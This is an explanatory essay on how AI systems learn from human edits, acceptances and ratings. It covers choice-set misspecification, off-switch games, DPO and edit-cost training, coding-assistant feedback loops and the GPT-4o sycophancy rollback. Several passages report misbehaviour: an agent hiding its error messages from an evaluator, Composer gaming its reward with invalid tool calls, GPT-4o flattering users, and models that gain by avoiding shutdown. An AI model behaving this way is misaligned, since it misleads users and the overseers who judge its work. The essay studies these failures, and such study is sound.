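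Override rates also did not show which judges were better. Angelova and colleagues found that stronger and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar on the algorithm's inputs. The weaker judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. After a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the stronger judges' rate barely changed. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the stronger ones gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and less to race.

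The researchers then trained a model to imitate each group's release decisions using only the information available to the algorithm. The two models led to almost identical misconduct rates, both slightly higher than the original algorithm's. The stronger judges did better than the model that imitated them, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. A developer who selected the best judges and trained on their decisions would have gained nothing, because the facts that made those decisions better were not in the model's inputs. Adding details from the pretrial reports seemed to improve the imitation of the stronger judges a little, but the estimates were too imprecise to be sure.

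## What can a learning system infer from an edit, or from its absence?

An edit is informative only when compared with what else the person could have done. The clinician who changed only Anna's greeting may have chosen to leave the dose alone, or may have been unable to change it. A system that learns from edits therefore has to assume what else people could have done, because it can't learn this from a log of drafts and final versions.

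*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) presents a general theory of learning from people. The paper is about robots, but the mathematics applies equally to a system that drafts letters. The learning system treats each piece of feedback as a roughly rational choice from a choice set, the set of responses the person could have given. The choice set is sometimes explicit, as when someone compares two outputs side by side, but often it is implicit. For example, a person who switches a robot off could have done nothing, so the robot can infer that the person preferred stopping to whatever it was about to do.

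The theory gives the probability that a person chooses option c:

P(c | r, C) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) ÷ [sum of exp(β × r(ψ(c′))) over every option c′ in C]

C is the choice set. The reward function r, which the learner is trying to infer, gives each outcome a number for how much the person values it. The grounding function ψ maps each option to its outcome, which for an edit is the resulting text. β measures how rational the person is. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person picks the best option more reliably. The options the person did not choose affect the probability only through the sum.

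The learner then updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule:

P(r | c) = P(c | r, C) × P(r) ÷ Z

P(r) is the probability the learner gave to r before seeing the choice, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities of all candidate reward functions add up to 1. For several independent pieces of feedback, the learner multiplies the choice probabilities.

People do not really choose by this formula, but it seems fairly robust. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites theoretical work by Skalse and Abate, who found that it is robust to quite a range of mistakes about how people behave, while a model that assumes perfect choices is robust to none.

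Jeon and colleagues explain that a learner can interpret a correction as the best of all the corrections the person could have made (the choice set), or just as an improvement on the original. Preference learning from edit pairs uses the second interpretation. The first gets more information from each edit, but it depends on the learner having the right choice set. Jeon and colleagues warn that implicit choice sets are risky because nobody observes them directly.

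### What one greeting can teach

Suppose a drafting system is trying to learn what Anna's clinician values. Under hypothesis S the clinician values substance, and under hypothesis T only tone. The clinician can make at most one change, and the possible actions have these values:

| Action | Value under S | Value under T |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the dose | 3 | 0 |
| Change the greeting | 1 | 1 |
| Change nothing | 0 | 0 |

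The learner starts with a belief of 50% in each hypothesis and sets β to 1. The clinician changes the greeting.

If the software locks the dose and the learner has that information, the choice set contains only the last two actions. Both hypotheses then give the new greeting the same probability, e¹ ÷ (e¹ + e⁰), or 73%, so the belief in S correctly stays at 50%.

Now suppose the learner wrongly assumes that the clinician could have corrected the dose. The probability of the greeting edit becomes:

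- under S: e¹ ÷ (e³ + e¹ + e⁰) = 2.72 ÷ 23.80 = 11.4%
- under T: e¹ ÷ (e⁰ + e¹ + e⁰) = 2.72 ÷ 4.72 = 57.6%

The belief in S falls to 11.4 ÷ (11.4 + 57.6), or about 17%. Each further greeting edit divides the odds on S by about five, so after five such edits the belief is about 0.03%. Even if the clinician cares about doses more than anything else, more of these edits make the learner more certain of the opposite. Assuming that the clinician is more rational makes the error worse. With β set to 2, a single edit reduces the belief in S to about 2%.

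The belief would have fallen by the same amount if the clinician had sent the letter unchanged, because a new greeting has the same value under S as under T, and so does doing nothing. All the apparent evidence comes from the absence of a correction that the clinician had no way to make.

### Wrong assumptions about the choice set

This kind of mistake is called choice-set misspecification. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, illustrate it with a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because they notice only its flashy packaging and miss a cheaper pack with more peanuts on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packs will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

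Freedman and colleagues tested such mistakes in simulations on four 20-by-20 grids, where some squares contained lava and one was the goal. A simulated person chose the best route from a limited set, based on how much they valued reaching the goal, avoiding lava and finishing quickly. A simulated robot saw the route and inferred how much the person valued the last two, once using the person's true choice set and once using a wrong one. The researchers then measured regret, which is how much worse the robot's own route was by the person's true values when the robot had used the wrong set instead of the true one.

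They sorted the mistakes into five classes and ran 24 cases of each:

| Choice set the robot assumed | Could the person choose the best option? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too small | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too large | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some options missing, others wrongly included | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too large | No | 0.228 |
| Some options missing, others wrongly included | No | 2.059 |

They excluded cases in which the person did something the robot's model ruled out, since the robot could then detect that its assumption was wrong. The median regret was zero in every class, so most mistakes did no harm. The high average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, the worst at 24.7.

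The first two rows mirror each other, which reflects a general result that Freedman and colleagues prove. If a person would give the same feedback from either of two choice sets, and the robot is as likely to mistake the first for the second as the reverse, then the harmful and helpful mistakes cancel out and the average regret is zero. These conditions probably don't hold for edit controls. Developers are probably more likely to overlook a limit on what users can change than to imagine one, and a cosmetic control removes the best option, so users would often give different feedback without it.

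The locked dose belongs in the fourth row, because the learner assumed the person had one option they didn't have, and that option was the best one. The inference can be even less accurate in the fifth row, where the person's choice may be the worst option in the assumed set. In one case, the simulated person could choose only between two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's assumed set contained shorter routes with less lava and nothing worse than the chosen route. The robot therefore inferred that the person wanted a long walk through lava, which was the opposite of what they wanted.

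A developer could make this mistake with Anna's letter by keeping only the letters that clinicians edited. The assumed choice set would then leave out "change nothing", and changing the greeting would be the worst remaining action under S. Belief in S would fall to 14% instead of 17%, a small difference in this example.

### When nobody notices the error

The shopper was free to buy the cheaper peanuts, but an option that a person doesn't notice might as well not exist. Similarly, a clinician may have a text box that allows any change but not see that the dose is wrong. This clinician is choosing between a new greeting and no change, just like the clinician whose software locked the dose. The calculation is the same, and the learner makes the same mistake if it treats the error as one the clinician saw and left.

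Freedman and colleagues found that even a small blind spot in the options a person considers can mislead a robot that learns from the person's choices. On a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, although the best route avoided the lava and did not reach the goal. The robot assumed that the person had considered and rejected the best route, and its regret was 0.666.

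*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) studied inattention directly, using simulated drivers who tended to overlook ice on the road. A standard learning method that assumed the drivers saw everything could attribute their behaviour only to a liking for ice or to random error. The policy it learned drove more erratically than the original drivers, favoured a different patch of ice and sometimes missed the destination. A model that allowed for inattention fitted the behaviour much better, but the test was easier for it because the researchers had used the same kind of model to create the drivers.

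A developer can look up which paragraphs the software locks, but not what a clinician noticed. The best available substitute may be an estimate of how often people notice. The physicians in Biro's study caught roughly a third of erroneous drafts. With a similar estimate, that clinicians notice one wrong dose in three, one greeting edit lowers the learner's belief in S from 50% to 44%, and five lower it to 22%. That is far better than 0.03%, but the belief will keep falling if this clinician never notices wrong doses.

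The example is unrealistic in one respect, because the learner has to know that the dose is wrong to know that correcting it would be worth 3. Developers usually don't know which drafts contain errors, and would like to treat an unchanged dose as evidence that it was right. How good that evidence is depends on p, the share of drafts with a wrong dose, and d, the share of wrong doses that clinicians correct. If clinicians never change a correct dose, then:

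P(wrong dose | unchanged) = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose 10% of drafts have a wrong dose. If clinicians correct 95% of the wrong doses, only 0.6% of the unchanged doses are wrong, so the absence of an edit is excellent evidence that a dose is right. If they correct a third, 6.9% of the unchanged doses are wrong. If they correct none, 10% are wrong, the same as before review, so the absence of an edit provides no evidence.

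### How much is silence worth?

Some researchers are more optimistic about learning from what people leave alone. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, point out that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a robot can learn what they want from how things are when it arrives. An untrodden carpet, for example, suggests that people have been avoiding it. An unedited draft may be weaker evidence, because a clinician may spend less than a minute on it, whereas people who live with a carpet have had plenty of time to notice it.

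Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, try to learn from the moments when a person supervising a robot does not step in. They argue that existing methods waste this information. In their model, the probability that the person intervenes is:

Φ(value of the person's own action − expected value of the robot's action − c)

The cumulative normal distribution, Φ, turns the difference into a probability, which is 50% when the difference is zero. The term c is the effort of intervening. The expected value depends on what the person thinks the robot will do, because they must decide before seeing it act.

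Suppose correcting a wrong dose has a value of 3, and looking up the prescription and correcting the dose takes effort equal to 1 on the same scale. A clinician who already knows the dose is wrong will correct it with probability Φ(3 − 1), or 98%. A clinician who thinks 95% of doses are right expects to gain only 0.15 by checking, so the probability falls to Φ(0.15 − 1), or 20%, even if this particular dose is wrong. The absence of an edit therefore becomes weaker evidence that an output is right as people come to trust the system, whether or not that trust is justified.

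In four simulated tasks, Korkmaz and Bıyık's method did as well as or better than five alternatives. The simulated supervisors intervened according to the researchers' own model, which gave the method an advantage, but the researchers also tested it with real people. Their model still treats the supervisor as a somewhat noisy expert. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) assumes that the expert always knows the best correction, and lists this as a limitation.

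A developer can also measure how often people accept an output out of laziness. *Bsmooth* (2016), a study of a system that asks users what they mean by ambiguous search terms, compared how often people chose an option explicitly with how often they accepted it as the default. The rates were fairly close, so accepting the default was nearly as informative as an explicit choice. But most people can tell that "angelina jolie" is a name without looking anything up. Detecting a wrong dose takes more work, so the two rates might be much further apart.

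Rewarding silence may also teach a system to hide its errors. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses a simple theoretical case in which an AI agent installs software and a human evaluator sees only a log of the results. The agent can suppress its error messages, and doing so becomes its best strategy if the evaluator isn't sceptical enough about missing messages.

### Should the learner assume less?

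Freedman and colleagues tentatively recommend assuming a large choice set, because this makes the worst kind of mistake less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend the opposite. They describe a user who steers a robot arm with a joystick and can't keep a cup of coffee level, so some spills in every demonstration. A robot that assumes the user could have made any movement will infer that the user wanted to spill the coffee.

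Assuming that people always pick the best option they have, researchers have proved that, in the worst case, a learner that overestimates what people can do becomes certain of the wrong goal, while one that underestimates it learns nothing. In a study by the same researchers with 10 students and three tasks, a robot that compared each demonstration only with similar or simpler movements estimated the students' goals more accurately than one that assumed they could make any movement.

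For cosmetic controls, Jonnavittula and Losey seem to have the better advice, because the missing option is usually the most valuable one. In Freedman and colleagues' results, assuming too many options was harmless on average when the person could choose the best option and harmful when they could not. It also tended to leave their robot less certain than it should have been, whereas Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, if people choose perfectly, assuming too many options can only make a learner more certain. In the example of Anna's letter, it makes the learner more certain.

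A learner can also err by assuming that users can change too little. If it always treats the dose as locked, it could never discover that a user cares only about tone. It also can't rely on the log alone to learn what users are able to do. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if a fairly rational user can make only two kinds of movement, one much better than the other, there is at most a 29% chance of seeing the worse one in 50 demonstrations. Similarly, a log without dose corrections doesn't prove that clinicians couldn't make them.

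Another approach is to estimate whether a correction concerns anything the learner can represent. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a person who pushes a robot arm away from their body. The robot has no measure of its distance from people, but the push also moves the arm closer to the table, so a standard learner would infer that the person wants the arm near the table.

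Bobu and colleagues' method checks whether the push was an efficient way to produce the change that the robot detected. It estimates β as:

β = k ÷ [2 × (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

In this formula, u is the person's push, u* is the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the things the robot measures, and k is the number of dimensions of the push. A sideways push moves the arm toward the table less efficiently than a push straight down, so β is low and the robot learns little from it. In a study with 12 people, this method reduced regret when the corrections concerned something the robot did not measure, but made no significant difference when they concerned something it did measure.

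A fuller version, in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), has the robot estimate β and the person's goal together. If no goal explains the person's behaviour, the robot's beliefs about the goal change little. The researchers acknowledge that a robot considering many possible goals may find one that explains a correction fairly well even when the person wanted something else.

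This limitation is serious for cosmetic edits. A clinician who cares only about tone would change the greeting, so the edit looks perfectly rational under T. With the wrong choice set, the edit's probability under S never exceeds one-third, whatever the value of β, while its probability under T approaches 100% as β grows. Estimating β would therefore make the learner more confident in the wrong hypothesis. The method is more useful for edits that fit none of the learner's hypotheses.

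Learners can also be wrong about why people give feedback. The *Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes work by Milli and Dragan on people who are trying to teach a learner and people who are just trying to get a task done. In that work, mistaking people doing a task for teachers always did more harm than the reverse. A clinician editing a letter is usually trying to send a good letter, so a developer would be safer not to assume the edit is meant to teach the system.

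### When is it worth asking a person?

A system's inferences about people also affect how much it has to gain from their oversight. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that has a plan but is unsure how much the plan is worth to a human. The robot can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. If the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better if the plan could be either good or bad, so the robot has no reason to disable its off switch.

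Suppose the plan is equally likely to be worth 4 or −2 to the human, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 1 on average. Waiting for a perfect human is worth 2, because the human stops the bad plans. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability q, waiting is worth:

½ × 4 × (1 − q) − ½ × 2 × q = 2 − 3q

When q is above one-third, the robot does better by not asking. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

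The kind of mistake a reviewer makes also matters. A reviewer who approves everything makes waiting worth 1, the same as not asking. One who approves every good plan and stops a third of the bad ones makes waiting worth 1.33. Asking a reviewer who misses errors therefore loses only time, and any other losses come from reviewers who stop good plans.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about the plan's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

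advantage of waiting = σ² × (average slope) − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope is how quickly the human becomes more likely to approve the plan as its true value rises, and P(correction) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is worth more when the robot is uncertain and the human's decisions depend closely on the plan's value, and less when the human overrules the robot for reasons unrelated to that value.

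In this game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants, and the human knows the plan's value. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the human knows this value. When the AI has information that the human lacks, the AI sometimes does better by avoiding shutdown, even if the human is perfectly rational. These models describe idealised agents that calculate the value of asking, and they do not show that any drafting tool does so.

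The formula still suggests how cosmetic edits could weaken oversight of a system that reasoned this way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an agent that is too confident about what people value will be difficult to correct. After five greeting edits, the learner with the wrong choice set assigns a 99.97% probability to Anna's clinician caring only about tone. If the clinician then corrects a wrong dose, the probability of S rises only from 0.03% to 0.12%. It would take six such corrections in a row to bring it back above 50%.

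## What do language models learn when they are trained on human edits?

The standard ways of training a language model on edits start from two texts, the draft and the edited version, and don't reconstruct the user's choice set. What the model learns depends on how the developer turns those texts into a training target.

Developers were already using edits in 2024. When Meta trained Llama 3, some paid annotators chose the better of two responses and then edited it to improve it. Meta ranked the edited response above the chosen one, and the chosen one above the rejected one. In the same year, Gao and colleagues studied a system that inferred a user's tastes from edits to its summaries and emails. As Jeong and colleagues point out, that system dealt with one user over many rounds, and the experiments used only simulated edits. Misra and colleagues later adapted the same tasks to compare ways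 of learning from an original text and its edited version.

### Three ways to use an edit pair

In their notation, x is the context (the request and anything else the model receives), y is the model's draft, and y′ is the user's final version. The model writes y in context x with probability π(y | x).

Supervised fine-tuning makes the edited texts as probable as possible:

maximise the average of log π(y′ | x)

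This formula does not include the draft, so training treats words the user wrote the same as words the user left unchanged.

Preference learning uses both texts. Misra and colleagues use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs without a separate reward model. Let g(y) be the change in a text's log probability since training began:

g(y) = log [π(y | x) ÷ π_ref(y | x)]

Here π_ref is the model that wrote the drafts. DPO then does the following:

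maximise the average of log σ(β × [g(y′) − g(y)])

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The developer sets β, and a smaller β lets the model move further from π_ref. This β is unrelated to how rational the user is. The model scores well if training has raised the edited text's probability by a larger factor than it raised the draft's.

The third method treats the amount of editing as a cost. The developer first trains a separate model, f, to predict how much editing a draft will receive. The language model then writes new responses, and training adjusts it to do the following:

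minimise the average of f(x, y) + β × g(y)

The second term discourages the model from moving too far from π_ref. If f predicts perfectly, the ideal result is a reweighted version of the original model:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(−c(x, y) ÷ β)

In this formula, c(x, y) is the average amount of editing that response y would receive. Since f may be badly wrong about unusual responses, Misra and colleagues analyse a cautious version, which uses the highest amount of editing that the past data could plausibly support. They consider this version impractical to compute in general and did not run it.

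### Anna's letter under each method

Supervised fine-tuning on Anna's letter reinforces the wrong dose of 50 mg, which the model wrote itself. If the model had given 50 mg a probability of 60% and 5 mg a probability of 40%, training on the letter would raise the probability of 50 mg further.

Imitation can still reduce the error rate if clinicians correct some of the errors. Suppose 10% of drafts contain a wrong dose and clinicians correct a third of those. Then 6.7% of the sent letters have a wrong dose, and a model that imitated them perfectly would make the error at that rate. If clinicians kept correcting a third of the wrong doses, the rate would fall to 1.3% after five rounds of training. If they never corrected a wrong dose, it would stay at 10% however many letters the developer collected.

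Preference learning, by contrast, subtracts the draft's log probability from the edited letter's. Each log probability is a sum of one term per word, so the terms for the words the letters share, including the 50 mg dose, nearly cancel. They don't cancel exactly because the edited greeting comes first and can slightly change the probabilities of later words.

Preference learning compares the draft with the version the clinician sends, so the model learns nothing from drafts sent unchanged. This is an advantage over imitation when clinicians overlook errors, because imitation trains the model to repeat them. If a clinician corrects only a dose, the two versions differ only there, so nearly all of the training signal comes from the dose.

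An edit cost can actively favour a dangerous letter. Suppose clinicians always replace "Dear Patient" with "Dear Anna", which takes six single-character changes, and that correcting 50 mg to 5 mg takes one. The expected costs are:

| Draft | No wrong doses corrected | One in three corrected | All corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dear Anna", 5 mg | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Dear Anna", 50 mg | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
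| "Dear Patient", 5 mg | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| "Dear Patient", 50 mg | 6 | 6.33 | 7 |

The measured amount of editing is always smaller for the wrong letter with the pleasing greeting than for the correct letter with the stiff greeting, even if clinicians correct every wrong dose. Counting changed words would narrow the gap, because each correction would then count as 1, but the amount would still be smaller for the wrong letter whenever clinicians missed some wrong doses.

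Clinicians never edit the letter with the right greeting and the right dose, so the method doesn't penalize correct doses. But it favors them only weakly, and not at all if clinicians never correct the dose. The theory in Misra and colleagues' paper works with any measure of editing, so a developer could weight a changed dose far more heavily than a changed greeting. That would strengthen the signal from errors clinicians correct, but an error they miss would still add no penalty.

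### What the theory assumes about users

To prove that these methods work, Misra and colleagues need assumptions about how people edit. Let q(y′ | x, y) be the probability that a user who receives draft y turns it into y′. Their balance equation is:

q(y′ | x, y) ÷ q(y | x, y′) = π*(y′ | x) ÷ π*(y | x)

For example, if users are four times as likely to turn y into y′ as to turn y′ into y, the ideal model writes y′ four times as often as y. Users can sometimes make a text worse, as long as they improve it more often and in the right proportion.

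They also assume that users sometimes produce the best response, y*, whatever draft they start from:

q(y* | x, y) ≥ γ_min > 0

Under these assumptions, one round of editing reduces the gap between the model's output and the ideal to at most 1 − γ_min of its former size. In the dose example, clinicians corrected a third of the wrong doses, so γ_min was one-third and each round left two-thirds of the errors.

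Random changes of style satisfy the balance equation but mostly waste data. Suppose a model starts half its letters with "Dear Anna" and half with "Dear Ms Hall", and clinicians swap one greeting for the other in a tenth of the letters, regardless of which one the draft uses. In 100 letters, they make about five changes in each direction. These cancel out, so all three methods leave the model unchanged.

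The changes don't cancel out if the model starts by writing "Dear Anna" in 90 letters out of 100. Clinicians then make nine changes to "Dear Ms Hall" and one to "Dear Anna", only because more drafts had the first greeting. Imitation would move the model to an 82–18 split, while training on an edit cost would leave it at 90–10 because both greetings are edited equally often. With enough data, preference learning would produce an even split if β is 1, but if β is 0.1 the model would almost always write "Dear Ms Hall". None of these outcomes would help the clinicians, who would still change one greeting in ten. These figures are calculated from the formulas, as Misra and colleagues did not test random style changes.

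Errors that nobody corrects are a more serious problem for the theory. If no clinician ever changes 50 mg to 5 mg, the probability of getting from the wrong letter to the right one is zero. That makes γ_min zero too, so the theory no longer guarantees any progress. If clinicians never change 5 mg to 50 mg either, the left side of the balance equation is zero divided by zero, so the ideal proportions are undefined.

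Misra and colleagues define the best response by how much editing it needs, so the second assumption can hold even if the best letter has the wrong dose. Under this definition, all the letters that clinicians would leave alone tie, and the best of them is the one the original model was most likely to write. If that letter has a pleasing greeting and a wrong dose that clinicians don't notice, training based on the theory will favor the wrong letter. The theorems are about reducing edits, which is the same as improving the letters only if people edit what is wrong.

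### What happened with simulated users

The three methods have different weaknesses in theory. Imitation can leave some error however much data the developer collects. The size of that error depends on how far the drafts were from ideal and how much of the gap the users closed. Preference learning avoids this problem but requires pairs that cover the kinds of response the trained model might write. Learning from costs requires drafts that resemble the ideal responses and a cost that is simple to predict, such as a weighted sum of a few features.

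Misra and colleagues tested imitation and preference learning on summaries and emails. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the drafts, and a larger one, Qwen 3 32B, simulated a user editing them. The user had a hidden list of preferences for each kind of article, such as "second person narrative" or "brief". A "strong" user applied the whole list when editing, while a "weak" user applied a random part of it each time.

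The training data consisted of 20,000 summaries or 10,000 emails with their edits. Each trained model then wrote 200 new texts for a strong user. The table shows how much that user edited them, as the number of changes divided by the length of the draft, averaged over three runs:

| Training method | Summaries, strong users | Summaries, weak users | Emails, strong users | Emails, weak users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
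| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference learning | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between the trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Training models to imitate human edits greatly reduced later editing of their summaries when the training edits came from strong users, but barely reduced it when they came from weak users. The theory predicts this difference because weak users leave most drafts only partly improved. Preference learning worked better than imitation on weak users' edits, but on strong users' edits it produced worse summaries than no training, which the theory does not explain.

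Combining the two methods in one training run did best on summaries, though it barely helped with emails when the edits came from weak users. In the last row, a program chose among the trained models during the test, favouring those whose drafts had needed the least editing so far. This method was never the best, but it avoided very bad results. The main trends were the same when a different language model played the user.

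Some of the differences are unreliable because scores varied considerably between runs. Models trained with preference learning also tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, so the researchers cut off the repetition before scoring.

These results are good evidence that models can learn a writing style from edits, but they provide no evidence about factual errors. The simulated users edited only to satisfy their preferences, and the researchers scored a model by how much editing its texts received. A summary with an invented fact would therefore have scored well if its style matched those preferences. Misra and colleagues list a study with human users as future work.

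### What paid editors did

Human editors don't always make the changes a developer wants. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes feedback and edits that Nvidia collected to train models that criticise and revise other models' responses. More than 7,000 annotators from over 80 countries took part. Three to five people wrote feedback on each response, and separate annotators then edited the response to follow that feedback. The final set of examples for models to imitate contains 14,461 original responses with their edits.

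In the early stages, many editors ignored the feedback and made the changes they thought were needed. Wang and colleagues had some of these responses edited again, which gave them 3,274 responses with both a bad edit and a good one. The bad edits shortened a response by 122 characters on average, while the good ones lengthened it by about 33. The researchers suspect editors cut text because deleting is easier than writing. A developer who had only the bad edits might have concluded that the responses were too long.

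Each editor also had to write a summary of the changes. Wang and colleagues used a language model to compare this summary with the feedback, and dropped any feedback the summary did not address. The summaries describe what the editors were trying to do, which an ordinary edit log does not. But they are the editors' own accounts, and the researchers inferred from them which feedback the editors had used.

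They also filtered the feedback, keeping only the three pieces whose overall ratings agreed most closely, because they had noticed that annotators who disagreed with everyone else about a response tended to be mistaken. This is sensible for judgements of general helpfulness, but if only one annotator in five had noticed a serious factual error and rated the response much lower for it, the rule would probably have removed that annotator's feedback.

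After being trained to imitate the edits, a model often returned the original response unchanged, which the human editors had not done. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to copy as a shortcut. Human editors usually keep most of the opening of a response, so a model that copies the draft predicts most words correctly.

Their editing model received the draft as part of its input, which made copying easy. In Misra and colleagues' version of imitation, the model receives only the original request. But that model wrote the drafts, so imitating lightly edited versions mostly teaches it to keep writing as it already does.

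To discourage copying, Wang and colleagues created preference pairs that ranked a good edit above either an unchanged draft or an edit that ignored the feedback. An unchanged draft counted as a failure, whereas it counts as a complete success under Misra and colleagues' edit cost. Wang and colleagues could do this because they knew that each response needed work, having already excluded those that most annotators called perfect. They had also excluded responses so poor that an editor would have had to rewrite them.

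In March 2025, the finished system, which used separate models to draft, criticise and edit, scored 92.7 on Arena Hard, a test of general helpfulness. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 90.4. Edits can be useful training data when the developer controls who makes them and why.

### Training on what programmers accept

Companies that make coding assistants have published some of the most detailed accounts of learning from ordinary users. Cursor trains its suggestion model on whether users accept its suggestions. The model varies what it suggests, and training makes the suggestions that earned a reward more probable. This method requires responses to the current version of the model, so Cursor releases a new version and collects fresh data every 1.5 to 2 hours. According to Jackson and colleagues, the model handles over 400 million requests a day.

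After the training, the model made 21% fewer suggestions, and the acceptance rate was 28% higher. Assuming that programmers worked as much as before, the number of accepted suggestions therefore rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The training seems mainly to have reduced the number of suggestions that programmers would have rejected.

Cursor compared a newly trained version of its coding agent, Composer, with the previous one. The measure of how often the agent's changes stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. A change that stays in the code is better evidence than immediate acceptance, because the programmer has had time to run it, but it can still include bugs that nobody has found.

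Cursor's engineers also found that their rules for which data to keep had affected what their model, Composer, learned. Composer calls tools, for example to read a file or run a command, and the engineers at first discarded examples with invalid calls. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. They argue that such behavior is easier to catch with real users than in simulations, because people who need working code are "less forgiving". This is convincing for failures that stop people's work, but much less so for a security hole that causes no trouble for a year.

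Training on edits also requires a rule for what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a modified coding plug-in that records an acceptance when the user presses Tab. It records a rejection if the user makes other edits or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds, so a programmer who spends 15 seconds checking a suggestion before accepting it has already been recorded as rejecting it. In Misra and colleagues' method, by contrast, doing nothing counts in the model's favour.

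GitHub has relied less on direct rewards from users. To build a Copilot model that predicts a programmer's next edit, it first trained on pull requests, which are finished sets of changes that programmers submit for review. That model was too cautious and did worse than a language model without the special training. Pull requests leave out the order of the edits, the attempts people abandoned, and nearly all the cases where the right action was to change nothing. GitHub then recorded internal volunteers editing code, and found that a smaller, carefully chosen set of recordings produced better models than a larger one.

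An edit pair, which consists of a draft and its final version, leaves out some of the same information as a pull request. If Anna's clinician had changed the dose, looked up the prescription and changed the dose again, the pair would include the final dose but not the first change or the lookup.

GitHub's developers refined the next-edit model with rewards from a large language model that grades its suggestions. They revise the grading criteria when they find new kinds of bad suggestion. A grader can penalise code that a hurried programmer would accept, but it can also make mistakes. Any reward needs careful design. GitHub reports that an early version of another Copilot model learned to write longer suggestions by adding too many comments, until its developers penalised unnecessary ones.

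Acceptances still influence which next-edit model people get. GitHub tries its most promising candidates on a small share of real requests and compares how often programmers accept or hide the suggestions. One summer it tested nearly thirty candidates without finding a good enough replacement. The version it released in November showed 24.5% fewer suggestions and had a 26.5% higher acceptance rate, which implies about 4% fewer accepted suggestions in total. Choosing the best of many candidates by acceptance rate is a slower way of training for acceptance, even if no individual acceptance enters the training data.

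One model's faults can also pass to the next. VS Code's *Building the new GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions Model* (2026) explains that some of the training data for Copilot's newest suggestion model came from an older model's output, which a language model had filtered for quality. If the older model had learned a fault that users tended to accept, the new one could learn it too unless the filter caught it.

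Even a large company can struggle to tell from users' responses whether a model has improved. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports that one version of the new system reduced dismissed suggestions by about 10%, but the result was not statistically significant after correction for the number of measures tested.

Direct training on users' responses may become more important for Copilot. When GitHub announced that it would train on data from individual users, it cited earlier training on Microsoft employees' data, which had raised acceptance rates in several programming languages. A model trained on what people accept should produce more of it, so the higher rates confirm that the training worked as intended. Showing that the code had fewer faults would require a separate measure, such as running tests on it.

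### Thumbs-up ratings and sycophancy

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI had used users' approval both as a reward and as a test, and the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its responses flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

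The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this, combined with other changes, weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and probably made the sycophancy worse. However, the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI did not publish a test that isolated the effect of the ratings.

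OpenAI's checks before the release missed the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Those trials use measures like thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, so they were likely to share the new reward's bias. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

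*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's first statement, in which the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. OpenAI still considers the ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The two views are easier to reconcile if thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings count as different kinds of evidence, since a thumbs-up may only mean that the user enjoyed the answer.

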